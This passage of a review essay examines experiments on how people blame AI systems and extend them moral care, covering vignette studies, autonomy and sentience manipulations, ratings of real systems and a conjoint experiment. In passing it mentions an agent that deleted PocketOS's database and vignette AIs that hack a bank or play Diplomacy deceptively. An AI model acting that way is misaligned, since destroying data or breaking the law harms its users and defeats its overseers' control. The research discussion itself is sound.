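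Part of the difference comes from the way the two teams asked the question. Separate scales measure how much blame each party deserves, and shared points measure how one party compares with the rest. If people simply divided the points in proportion to the blame they saw, then:

AI's share = 100 × (AI's blame / total blame for all parties)

Suppose someone would give the programmer, the company and the government 80 out of 100 each on separate blame scales, and the AI 20. These ratings total 260, so scaling them to total 100 gives the AI 7.7 points, almost exactly what Joo found. A score of 8 can therefore reflect a fair amount of blame.

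Now suppose this person blames the AI twice as much, at 40, and blames everyone else as much as before. The AI's share rises to 14 points and each human party's share falls from 31 to 29. The human parties' shares would also fall if this person had shifted blame from them to the AI, so shared points can't show whether the AI has become a scapegoat.

Joo's second experiment used separate scales from 1 to 7, so we can check this reasoning against her own data. For a plainly described AI, people gave 2.4 to the AI, 5.8 to the programmer, 5.6 to the company and 5.0 to the government. The table below shows the AI's score on a scale from 0 to 100 and its share, both for this AI and for Carro and Lagnado's AI that chose the means, in the experiment with a developer.

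| Experiment | AI's own score | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado, separate scales | 68 | 37 |
| Joo, separate scales | 23 | 9 |
| Joo, shared points | not measured | 8 |

The format explains why 23 and 8 can describe much the same opinion, but not why Carro and Lagnado's AI scored 68 when Joo's, rated on its own scale, scored 23. The most likely reason is that the stories differed, since an AI that weighs its options and decides to rob a bank is easier to blame than software that mislabels photos. Joo also collected her data in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people had talked to an AI that seemed able to decide anything.

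The number of parties also matters. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide responsibility between only two parties. In one of their four experiments, 602 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made errors in processing loans. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. When both members were human, people gave the employee they were asked about roughly 51 to 54 of the 100 points. When the other member was an AI, they gave the employee about 65, leaving about 35 for the AI.

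This is a much bigger share than 8, but the AI still got a smaller share than a human colleague would have. The same participants saw the AI as less autonomous than its human teammate, and this statistically accounted for somewhat under half of the shift. In two other experiments, people imagined themselves as the employee and took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, even though this meant blaming themselves for something they had no particular reason to think they had done.

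### Does a machine that feels get more blame?

Joo also asked people how much agency and experience they saw in each AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, they saw little agency (2.5) and even less experience (1.6). People who saw more of either assigned more responsibility to the AI, with correlations of 0.36 for agency and 0.39 for experience. When Joo included both in one statistical model, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with about 4 more points of responsibility, compared with only about 1 for each extra point of agency.

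This is nearly the reverse of the 2007 mind survey, in which agency predicted who deserved punishment and experience hardly did. It also counts against the separate-paths prediction, under which signs of feeling shouldn't affect blame. Joo's explanation is that someone has to understand feelings to grasp what their actions do to others, so an AI without feelings may not seem like a proper moral agent. Another possibility is that people see little point in blaming something that can't feel remorse.

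The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Joo measured experience with two questions, and one was whether the AI had a personality, which isn't the same as being able to feel. People who think photo software has emotions may also be unusual in other ways.

Her two later experiments could better show cause and effect because she randomly assigned people to read a plain or a humanlike description of the AI. In one, the humanlike AI was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. People blamed Tay more than the plain AI (3.0 against 2.4 out of 7). But the description raised both perceived agency and experience, so it is unclear which increased the blame.

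In the other experiment, people divided 100 points among five parties. The AI's share was 10.2 when it was described as Tony, who can make intentional decisions and likes to play the guitar, and 5.8 when it had no such description. The company's share was 23.2 with the description and 29.5 without it. Joo treats this as a sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. But she used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither result would be statistically significant at the usual threshold with the more common two-tailed test. The company's share may also have fallen only because any extra points for the AI had to come from the other parties. In the experiment with separate scales, people blamed the company slightly more when the AI was humanlike.

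Dawtry and Callan reached a different conclusion about feeling. They found that perceived agency predicted blame, and that perceived experience added nothing to the prediction once they had accounted for agency. Their participants attributed more agency to "autonomous robots" than to "machines" and blamed the robots more, but attributed almost no experience to either. Since hardly anyone thought a fabrication robot could feel, the study had little chance of detecting an effect of feeling, though it does show that people will blame a machine they think feels nothing.

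### When people blame machines more than humans

Carro and Lagnado's participants were more lenient toward the AI than toward a human who did the same thing, but in research on cars, people are often harsher toward the machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. They blamed automated drivers more than human ones in both simple and complex traffic situations.

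*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* complicates this. In five of six accident scenarios, people blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same accident. In the sixth they strongly favored the automated car, which the researchers traced in a follow-up experiment to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the accident. They concluded that people rely on stereotypes of what machines and humans do well, rather than holding machines to a higher standard in general.

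The comparison also changes when a human and a machine share the driving. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study in which people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers had made an error. People also blame the user of an automated car less than they would blame a driver. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), people shifted blame toward other parties as the human became less involved in the harm.

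*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three experiments in which 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and the military. In each case, a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third experiment, more blame for one party meant less for the other. This is another reason to suspect that people in the bank-hacking experiments blamed the AI less for following Brown's orders because they blamed Brown, although the developer's negligence did not reduce blame for the AI.

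These results conflict less if people ask roughly the same questions about machines and humans: what did they know, and could they have acted differently? In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how much knowledge matters with 513 Americans. Jarvis, who is either an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis knows about the pollution in only some versions. Either a dry season makes many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers.

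Knowledge had by far the largest effect on how much participants blamed the robot, the employee and the company. Participants thought the robot really knew about the pollution, and didn't prefer to put "knew" in quotation marks when Stuart and Kneer gave them the option. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company, even though they thought its action was equally wrong.

Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame a human more when someone is harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people become wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. The evidence is thin, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

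People also assume an AI knows more when it has made a choice. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses at 52 when it followed orders and 69 when it chose the means, although it carried out the same hack in both cases. An automated car presumably chooses its own steering, and it is built to drive, so people have little reason to excuse it. An AI that obeys a bank robber seems to have had less choice, whereas an employee who obeys one could have refused.

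### How the four predictions do on blame

The tool prediction fits these results worst. It holds that autonomy changes little, but people blamed the AI more when it chose the means, and the military robot more when it was sophisticated. The willingness to blame machines also extends beyond English-speaking countries. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people in the US, Japan and Germany rated the responsibility of military AI systems above the midpoint of the scale.

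The tool prediction is right that people still blame the humans behind the system. They blamed the negligent developer more than the AI that chose to rob the bank, and they blamed the robot's officer and operator just as much when the robot was more capable. But contrary to the prediction, they also blamed the machine.

Blame rose with autonomy in these experiments, which fits the other three predictions. Those predictions differ about care, which none of the experiments measured. Joo's results are slight evidence against separate-paths, because people who saw more feeling in an AI also blamed it more, but this is only a correlation.

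The plateau doesn't fit any of the three very well, because all three predict that blame will keep rising as the AI decides more. They would fit better if they tied blame to who makes the wrongful choice. An AI that picks an illegal way to carry out someone else's request has already made that choice, so giving it goals of its own may not make it look much guiltier.

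## Who is cared for: an assistant described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither

The bank-hacking experiments measured blame but not care. Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis did the reverse in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They ran four online experiments with 2,702 American adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. All participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant", then rated its mind and answered questions about how people should treat AI.

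### Corion and the cool breeze

The assistant, Corion, does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Participants read seven statements about it and a short example. The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and "acts completely independently from others in the world". When a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, it turns itself on, sets aside its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion can never turn itself on and stays off through the breeze until someone wants a new calculation.

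The sentience descriptions use the same breeze. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure and stays mildly content for a long time afterwards. The non-sentient one has no senses, moods or emotions, so it doesn't notice the breeze.

The researchers based these descriptions partly on three pilot studies with 374 other people. These participants associated autonomy with independence, self-control and changing one's own goals, and sentience with emotions, pain, pleasure and self-awareness. They associated free will with both, so the two ideas overlap in ordinary use.

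Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and general mind on scales from 0 to 100. The other questions used scales from 1 to 7 and covered four topics:

- Moral treatment: six statements, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".
- Fairness: three statements, for example that considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs too.
- Perceived harm: three statements, for example that AI may harm future generations.
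- Support for bans: three statements, for example in favor of a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

The first two are the measures of care.

### Inferring feeling from action, and action from feeling

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, and its 254 participants read nothing about sentience. Those who read about the autonomous Corion agreed more with the statements about moral treatment (d = 0.44) and fairness (d = 0.33), in each case by a little over half a point on the 7-point scale. They also saw AI as more harmful (d = 0.28), but their support for bans was not reliably higher (d = 0.12).

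They also rated Corion about 30 points higher out of 100 on sentience (d = 1.30), although the description gave it no feelings. Experiment 2 varied only sentience, and its 256 participants rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy (d = 1.64).

The paper cites earlier studies in which people made similar inferences. When people heard that an unseen thing could feel or perceive, they assumed that it could also move around by itself. People also attributed more sentience to figures on a screen when the figures moved in a goal-directed way. But the paper also cites a 2021 study by Ruth Frischknecht in which autonomy made people less willing to attribute pain and pleasure to technology, consistent with the trade-off prediction. Corion may have produced the opposite result because its autonomy included its own motives and interests.

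The inference makes Experiment 1 hard to interpret, because the extra care may have come from the feelings people imagined rather than from autonomy itself. If so, the separate-paths prediction could still be right.

### When the description settles whether Corion can feel

Experiments 3 (741 participants) and 4 (1,451 participants) help separate these explanations because they varied both traits at once. Each participant read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In Experiment 4, the researchers removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in case they were influencing people.

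Because the description stated whether Corion could feel, participants had much less to infer. Describing it as autonomous still made them see it as more sentient, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

In both experiments, people showed the least care for Corion when it had neither trait. In Experiment 4, they did not show reliably more care when it had both traits than when it had only one. The results of Experiment 3 were similar, except that Corion scored higher on moral treatment when it had both traits than when it was only autonomous.

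The paper reports these results as F statistics, which compare the variation that a trait accounts for with the variation left over. When the groups are of about equal size, one can convert F to a difference in standard deviations:

effect ≈ 2 × √(F / residual degrees of freedom)

The residual degrees of freedom are roughly the number of participants, here 1,447. For moral treatment in Experiment 4, F was 21.40 for autonomy, 27.98 for sentience and 8.68 for their interaction. Dividing each F by 1,447, taking the square root and doubling it gives 0.243, 0.278 and 0.155.

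The 0.243 is the average of autonomy's effect on care for a Corion that can feel and its effect on care for one that can't. Each effect differs from that average by the size of the interaction, 0.155. Autonomy therefore raised care by about 0.40 (0.243 + 0.155) when Corion couldn't feel, but by only about 0.09 (0.243 − 0.155) when it could. This table compares each description with the Corion that has neither trait, and its other entries are calculated the same way.

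| Corion in Experiment 4 | Moral treatment | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous only | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Sentient only | +0.43 | +0.41 |
| Both | +0.52 | +0.42 |

Autonomy alone raised care almost as much as sentience alone. The figures in the first row are also very close to the 0.44 and 0.33 from Experiment 1, and this similarity is the paper's best evidence that autonomy affects care directly. Participants in Experiment 1 were free to imagine that Corion had feelings, and many did. In Experiment 4 the description ruled feelings out, and far fewer participants imagined them. If autonomy raised care mainly through imagined feelings, its effect should have been much smaller in Experiment 4.

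The researchers put more weight on perceived sentience. In exploratory analyses of Experiment 4, they found signs that perceived autonomy and sentience helped explain people's moral concern. But those analyses depend on correlations between ratings that the same people gave in one sitting, so the comparison between experiments is probably a better guide, though an imprecise one. The margin of error is about ±0.25 in Experiment 1 and ±0.15 for the first row of the table, so imagined feelings may still have contributed to people's concern.

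Sytsma and Machery proposed that people treat agency and feeling as separate grounds for moral standing. Perhaps a second trait added so little because either ground is enough to bring an AI under the general rule that one shouldn't mistreat it. The ratings of Corion's mind fit this explanation. People saw much more mind in the Corion that was only sentient than in the one that was only autonomous, and the most in the one with both traits, but their care for the three was about equal. Care did not simply rise with how much mind people saw, which fits poorly with the joint-rise prediction that autonomy raises care by making people see more mind in an AI.

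None of the experiments included a neutral description, so every comparison is between a Corion that has a trait and one that explicitly lacks it. A Corion that can't turn itself on and has no senses sounds like a pocket calculator. Reading about it may have lowered people's concern for AI, while the other three descriptions left it roughly where it was. That would also explain the results in the table, but greater autonomy might then do little to raise concern for an AI that people already think of as more than a calculator.

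### Autonomy against sentience

The researchers pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found that sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did (average d of 0.90 against 0.70). These averages include the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience. In the first two experiments, each description changed ratings of the trait it described by around d = 3, which mostly shows that participants had read the text.

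Sentience still had a larger effect than autonomy when the researchers left those ratings out, but the remaining outcomes included general mind perception, where the gap is very wide. In Experiment 4, sentience raised perceived mind by about 2.0 standard deviations and autonomy raised it by about 0.7. The gap is much smaller for care. The table below gives the effects in standard deviations, with those for Experiments 3 and 4 converted from F as before. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant, and "~0" marks such an effect when it was 0.06 or less in either direction.

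| Outcome | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Support for bans | 0.12* | ~0 | ~0 | 0.30 | −0.15 | ~0 |

The six effects on care average 0.26 for autonomy and 0.28 for sentience, or 0.22 and 0.28 if larger experiments are given more weight. Sentience probably matters a little more, but the difference is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. All these effects are small to medium, and autonomy is one of several features that raise concern for AI, along with human-likeness and prosocial behavior.

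### Threat without bans

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, although only slightly in the largest. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where the description didn't mention autonomy and people assumed a good deal of it. When the description specified how autonomous Corion was, sentience no longer had this effect. The researchers suggest that people in Experiment 2 were reacting to the autonomy they inferred. If so, people who fear a sentient AI mostly fear what it might do. The researchers also note that Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of AI had changed.

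The same description therefore made people think AI deserved better treatment and made them more afraid of it. These reactions are compatible, just as most people would be afraid to meet a tiger but think it is wrong to hurt one.

Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and did not change it in Experiment 4, so sentience probably has no consistent effect.

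The experiments can't rule out that fear of autonomous AI raises support for bans. People who saw AI as more harmful supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If the extra fear in Experiment 1 had carried over to bans in line with the correlation there, support would have risen by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.51). The observed difference was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 254 people. In Experiment 4, the expected rise was about 0.06, also too small to detect. Corion may not have frightened people enough to produce a detectable change in support for bans.

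The questions about bans were also not closely related to the story. Someone worried about assistants that set their own goals might not want to ban AI-enhanced humans, and might care more about whether someone can switch the assistant off.

### How much Corion can tell us about real agents

Participants rated Corion's mind, but the statements about care, harm and bans were about "robots/AIs" in general. All four predictions concern care for the system whose autonomy changes. Participants had just read about Corion and probably had it in mind. If so, the general wording would have weakened the effect, and care for Corion itself may have risen by more. But someone could also decide that society needs rules for treating such machines without feeling any concern for Corion.

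One of the statements about moral treatment is that physically damaging robots or AIs "without their consent" is wrong. Only something with a will of its own can consent or refuse, so this statement is easier to agree with when Corion is described as autonomous, whether or not anyone feels sorry for it. Agreeing for that reason looks more like respect for another's wishes than sympathy, the distinction Theriault and Young drew between rational beings and children.

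Corion also has more freedom than most agents that people use at work. Carro and Lagnado separated an AI that chooses the means from one that also chooses the goal, but Corion chooses either nearly everything or nothing. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database chose its own means while working on someone else's task and, unlike Corion, didn't leave that task to read about the weather. The experiments can't show whether an agent like that would get more care than an ordinary chatbot. Corion's interest in wind also makes it seem curious, and curiosity is hard to picture without some kind of inner life, even when the text says that Corion feels nothing.

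Some AI companions come closer to Corion. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined open-source systems in which a timer wakes the model while the user is away. The model may then write a note about its own day or send the user a message. The study also included interviews with ten people who had built or modified such companions for themselves. These users understood the mechanisms and saw the wake-up as their own doing, but they still experienced what the agent did next as its own choice.

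People can evidently perceive autonomy in a system with far less independence than Corion has. But Feng and colleagues looked for users in sustained relationships with their companions, and nine of the ten described the AI as a romantic partner. These users' affection may have led them to see the AI as autonomous, rather than its perceived autonomy leading to their affection.

The most serious problem is a scene that appeared in every version. After the description, participants read about Corion's day at work. The morning goes well, but in the afternoon the boss tells Corion it is getting the blame for a mistake and has to work overtime, while all its colleagues stop work. So everyone who answered the questions about care had just read about a boss treating an AI in a way that would be unfair to a person.

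Every group gets the same scene, so the scene alone can't explain the differences between the groups, but it may affect them differently. Overtime keeps an assistant that would prefer to read about wind from doing so, even if it has no feelings, whereas a machine that can't turn itself on loses nothing. Autonomy might therefore raise care mainly when someone overrides the AI's preferences. An experiment could test this by giving half the participants a scene with an ordinary workday instead.

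It matters less that all the participants came from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared Prolific users with a nationally representative sample from 2024. The Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also expressed less moral concern for AI and perceived lower risks from it. The absolute levels of care are therefore a poor guide to American opinion. Random assignment still makes the comparisons between versions fair, though the effects might be larger or smaller among the general public.

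### The trade-off prediction without a misdeed

People cared more about the assistant when it was described as autonomous, contrary to the trade-off prediction. This is strong evidence that autonomy in itself does not make people care less about an AI.

The result is much weaker evidence about moral typecasting, because the autonomous Corion only changes its reading material. The boss is the only person who might be doing wrong, so the theory could even explain the extra care if people saw the autonomous Corion as more of a victim than the one that can't turn itself on.

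The tool prediction fails here as well. The results weaken the separate-paths prediction but don't rule it out. People attributed slightly more feeling to the autonomous Corion even when the text said it had none, which could explain the rise in care. But that slight difference would have to account for a rise about as large as the one in Experiment 1.

The remaining prediction is that blame and care rise together, and the paper tests only half of it because it reports no measure of blame. The bank-hacking experiments did measure blame, but with different participants and a very different AI, so the people who blame an autonomous AI more may not be the people who care about it more. The overtime scene would have been a good place to test this, because the boss already blames Corion and participants could have been asked whether they agreed. Some might have thought that an assistant with its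 own goals should answer for its own mistakes, while others might have taken its side against the boss.

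## Real AI systems rated for blame and care, and the features that raise care

Corion is fictional, but Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) studied real AI systems in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They asked 975 Americans to rate both blame and care for 14 systems, including ChatGPT, Siri and a Tesla, and 12 other entities, including a rock, a chicken and an adult human.

Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each, and answered eight questions on scales from 0 to 100. Each rating is the average of two answers:

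- Perceived agency: how far the entity can plan and work toward goals, and how far it can control itself.
- Perceived experience: how far it can feel physical or emotional pain, and how far it can feel pleasure.
- Moral agency: how wrong it would be for it to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for causing a bad outcome.
- Moral patiency: how wrong it would be to harm it, and how much moral concern it deserves.

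### Less care than an ant

The table shows the lowest-rated and highest-rated AI systems on each measure, with the lowest-rated entity of any kind and an adult human for comparison.

| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest entity | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Perceived experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | 96.9 |
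| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | 95.4 |

Jennie is a robot puppy for people who want company. Cicero is a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner, and the Tesla is a car with Full Self-Driving software.

People saw little mind in any of the 14 AI systems and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pain and pleasure as a rock. They gave the systems higher moral ratings, especially for moral agency, where the Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, ChatGPT as a cat and the Roomba as a crab. But all 14 scored below an ant on moral patiency. People also rated a river high on moral patiency while seeing almost no mind in it, so care doesn't depend only on mind.

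Jennie had the least agency of the 14 AIs and received the most care, as moral typecasting would predict. The other systems don't fit that pattern. The Roomba came last on both moral ratings, while the Tesla and Sophia, a humanoid robot that gives speeches, were among the top four on both.

AgentGPT was the system most like today's AI agents. Participants read that it carries out tasks autonomously and achieves complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks. They saw somewhat more agency in it than in ChatGPT, Alexa or Siri, and no more experience than in a rock. It ranked below the Tesla, Sophia and the emotional-support chatbots Replika and Wysa on moral agency. Its moral patiency rating was lower than those of Jennie, Sophia, the Tesla and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. So being described as autonomous slightly raised AgentGPT's perceived agency, but didn't give it the highest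 ratings for blame or care.

### A supervised car and an unsupervised vacuum cleaner

Autonomy alone does not seem to determine blame. Participants gave the Tesla more than twice as much moral agency as the Roomba, even though the descriptions they read said that the Tesla drives "with human supervision" and the Roomba cleans "without human help".

Cicero's ratings are similarly odd. People thought it was the most agentic of the 14 AIs, and they had just read that it uses deceptive strategies. Yet they rated it above only the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero in moral agency.

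Ladak and colleagues suggest that people are considering how much harm each system could do. A car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can seriously harm a vulnerable user, while Cicero can spoil a game of Diplomacy.

The questions encourage this way of thinking. Someone asked how wrong it would be for a Tesla to harm a person may picture a fatal crash and give a high number without thinking the car itself would be guilty. Participants may also have been thinking of the company, or of the car's price when they rated how wrong it would be to harm the car. Ladak and colleagues examined this in a supplementary analysis and think it is unlikely to explain their findings, but they acknowledge that two questions per rating can't fully separate an AI from its makers and owners.

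The four predictions vary only autonomy, but in practice companies also give more autonomous systems different jobs. An agent with access to a company's live database resembles the car, and one that sorts holiday photos resembles the Roomba. The public may therefore come to blame AI agents more because of what people trust them with.

### More perceived agency, more moral concern

Ladak and colleagues also examined how the ratings of mind and morality went together. For the 14 AIs, the best-fitting formulas were:

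moral agency = 31.5 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

moral patiency = 17.2 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

Suppose two AIs seem equally able to feel, but the second scores 10 points higher on agency. The formulas predict that the second AI will score 2.8 points higher on moral agency and 2 points higher on moral patiency.

The 0.20 is the most relevant number for typecasting, because a trade-off would make it negative.

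The formula compares AIs that seem to feel equally, so the 0.20 wouldn't include any care lost because agency made an AI seem less able to feel. If each point of agency lowered experience by k points, the total change in moral patiency would be 0.20 − 0.43k. This is negative only if k is more than about 0.47, which would be a steep loss when the AIs' average ratings for experience run from 5 to 17. In the Corion experiments, autonomy instead made people attribute more feeling to an AI.

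Ladak and colleagues then analyzed all 26 entities together to see whether perceived mind and moral ratings are linked the same way for AIs as for the other entities. The table shows how many points each moral rating rose for each extra point of perceived mind.

| Link | Other entities | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and moral agency | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Experience and moral agency | −0.01 | 0.10 |
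| Agency and moral patiency | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Experience and moral patiency | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The figures for AIs differ from those in the formulas because the analysis also fitted the other 12 entities. Perceived agency was linked to higher moral patiency almost twice as strongly for AIs as for other entities. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the usual links between mind and morality become less clear when something can have agency without being able to feel.

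The table also fits Joo's finding that people hold an AI more responsible when they think it can feel. For other entities, the perceived ability to feel had no such link with moral agency. The link for AIs was 0.26 in one analysis and 0.10 in the other, so its size is uncertain, but either value fits poorly with the separate-paths prediction.

### Why this is only a correlation

The formulas describe which ratings went together, but nobody tested whether making ChatGPT more agentic leads people to care about it more. People also gave all the ratings for an entity on one page, so someone who has grown fond of ChatGPT may rate it generously on everything, including its ability to plan and the concern it deserves. Caring about a system could also lead people to look for signs of a mind in it.

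A similar bias might explain why the link between agency and care looked stronger for AIs. People disagree about whether a machine has any mind at all, while almost everyone agrees that a cat can feel and a plate can't. Those who are open to the idea of a machine mind may rate every AI higher on every question. The analysis adjusts for each participant's average rating, but when AIs are analyzed together with cats and plates, that average covers all of them, so the adjustment doesn't fully remove a tendency to rate machines in particular more highly. When the researchers analyzed only the AIs, which removes more of this bias, the link fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

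Even if the association between agency and moral patiency were entirely causal, the effect would be modest. The most and least agentic AIs differ by 17.6 points on agency, which corresponds to 3.5 points of moral patiency. The formula predicts a moral patiency of only 28.8 for Jennie, 7 points below its actual rating, perhaps because people like puppies. Ladak and colleagues note that the four AIs rated highest on moral patiency all have physical bodies, though so does the Roomba, which was rated lowest.

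The gap is larger for blame. Among the 14 AIs, Cicero scored highest on agency and Jennie on experience. The formula gives an AI with both of those scores a moral agency rating of about 47, well below the Tesla's 54.6. Perceived mind accounts for only 11 percent of the variation in the AIs' moral agency and 18 percent in their moral patiency.

### Choosing which AI it is worse to harm

Researchers have to vary an AI's features themselves to find out which ones raise care. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) varied 11 features at once in a conjoint experiment, a method marketers use to find out which product features matter to customers.

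Their 1,163 American participants each saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose the one in each pair that would be more morally wrong to harm, for a total of 30,238 descriptions. Each participant's descriptions used seven of the 11 features. A computer picked the level of each feature at random, so an AI might be "not at all" autonomous, "somewhat" cooperative, and expressive of emotions "to a great extent".

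Because the levels were random, very autonomous AIs were no more likely than others to be cooperative or to have a human-like body. The researchers could therefore attribute differences in how often people chose AIs at each level of autonomy to autonomy itself. The difference between "not at all" and "to a great extent" was 10.6 percentage points, which means people chose non-autonomous AIs about 44 percent of the time and very autonomous ones about 55 percent.

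The table gives the effects in percentage points. Unless it states otherwise, each one compares "to a great extent" with "not at all".

| Feature | Effect on being chosen as worse to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Human-like body (against no body) | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
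| Communicates in human language | +11.3 |
| Autonomy | +10.6 |
| Complex program | +9.1 |
| Intelligence (against "somewhat") | +8.4 |
| Subject of experiments (against companionship) | −8.2 |
| Works for a business (against companionship) | −9.9 |
| Entertainment (against companionship) | −11.5 |

Each effect has a margin of error of about 2 or 2.5 points. Autonomy clearly raised care, as it did in the Corion experiment, which used very different methods. This is further evidence against the broad form of the trade-off prediction. But autonomy's effect was less than half that of emotion expression, and more than half of autonomy's effect came from the step between "not at all" and "somewhat". Most AI agents are presumably at least somewhat autonomous already, so further autonomy might raise care by only about 4 points.

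Earlier research on autonomy, which Ladak and colleagues review, was mixed. Lima and colleagues found that people were more willing to grant rights to AIs and robots described as "fully autonomous". Chernyak and Gary found that children showed more moral concern for a robot dog that seemed to move by itself than for one under a person's control. But Złotowski and colleagues found that autonomous robots made people more uneasy, partly because they seemed to threaten jobs and human uniqueness. As with Corion, people could feel both unease and moral concern.

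### An AI with morals

Moral judgment had the largest effect, although it was not reliably larger than that of emotion expression. This is a problem for moral typecasting, which predicts that people will see a moral agent as less of a victim. An AI that acts on its own judgments about right and wrong is about as clear a moral agent as a short description can provide. Gray and Wegner's participants gave more pain to Mother Teresa than to a radiology technician, but participants in this study were more protective of the AI with morals.

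A defender of typecasting could reply, as with Sytsma and Machery's aliens, that the AI hadn't done anything and that the question was about wrongness, not sensitivity to pain. This reply is partly convincing, but a defender who makes it gives up the prediction that matters here, that people will care less about AIs they see as moral agents.

Ladak and colleagues explain the result by noting that four of the five strongest features make an AI seem well disposed toward people. They suggest that humans see AI as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so grant it moral consideration only if it shows good intentions. This seems plausible, but the feature about acting on moral judgments was ambiguous. An AI could act on judgments that its user finds appalling, and participants presumably imagined one that agreed with them.

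Emotion expression is also ambiguous because participants could infer feelings from the emotions an AI expressed or respond to the behavior alone. The researchers described what the AIs do and avoided claiming that they feel anything, because some people think machines can't. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use ChatGPT and Replika, cites earlier findings that telling people an AI is sentient or conscious has had limited effects on how they see it, while social behavior such as expressing and recognizing emotions may do more to shape their moral attitudes. If that is right, companies could raise public concern for their AI products a good deal by changing how the products talk, without claiming that they feel anything.

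### A business agent and a companion

The effects can be added up to compare whole systems, with a score of 0 for a companion AI that has no autonomy, emotional expression or moral judgment. A very autonomous business agent gains 10.6 points for autonomy and loses 9.9 for its purpose, for a score of +0.7. A very expressive companion with no autonomy scores +22.1.

| AI | Autonomy | Emotion expression | Moral judgment | Purpose | Total |
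|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business agent | +10.6 | 0 | 0 | −9.9 | +0.7 |
| Expressive companion | 0 | +22.1 | 0 | 0 | +22.1 |
| Business agent with morals | +10.6 | 0 | +23.7 | −9.9 | +24.4 |
| Autonomous, expressive companion | +10.6 | +22.1 | 0 | 0 | +32.7 |

If the expressive companion and the ordinary business agent were alike in every other respect, people would choose the companion as worse to harm about 70 percent of the time. Being used for business lowers care for the agent by almost as much as its autonomy raises it. Use in entertainment or scientific experiments lowers care by similar amounts, so the difference could equally be described as companionship raising care. The business agent receives as much care as the companion only if it also acts on moral judgments.

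These sums rest on the strong assumption that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. Each published effect is an average over all the other features, and only about one participant in nine saw all four of the table's features together. The Corion experiments suggest that the assumption is wrong in at least one respect, because autonomy raised care much more when Corion couldn't feel than when it could. If emotion expression works like a description of feeling, the total for the autonomous companion is too high and the total for the unemotional business agent is too low.

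The sums also don't measure how much participants care, because even someone who sees nothing wrong with harming any machine had to choose one of the two. The definition of "artificial beings" included virtual copies of human brains and systems that may exist in the future, so some participants may have imagined something much more advanced than a chatbot.

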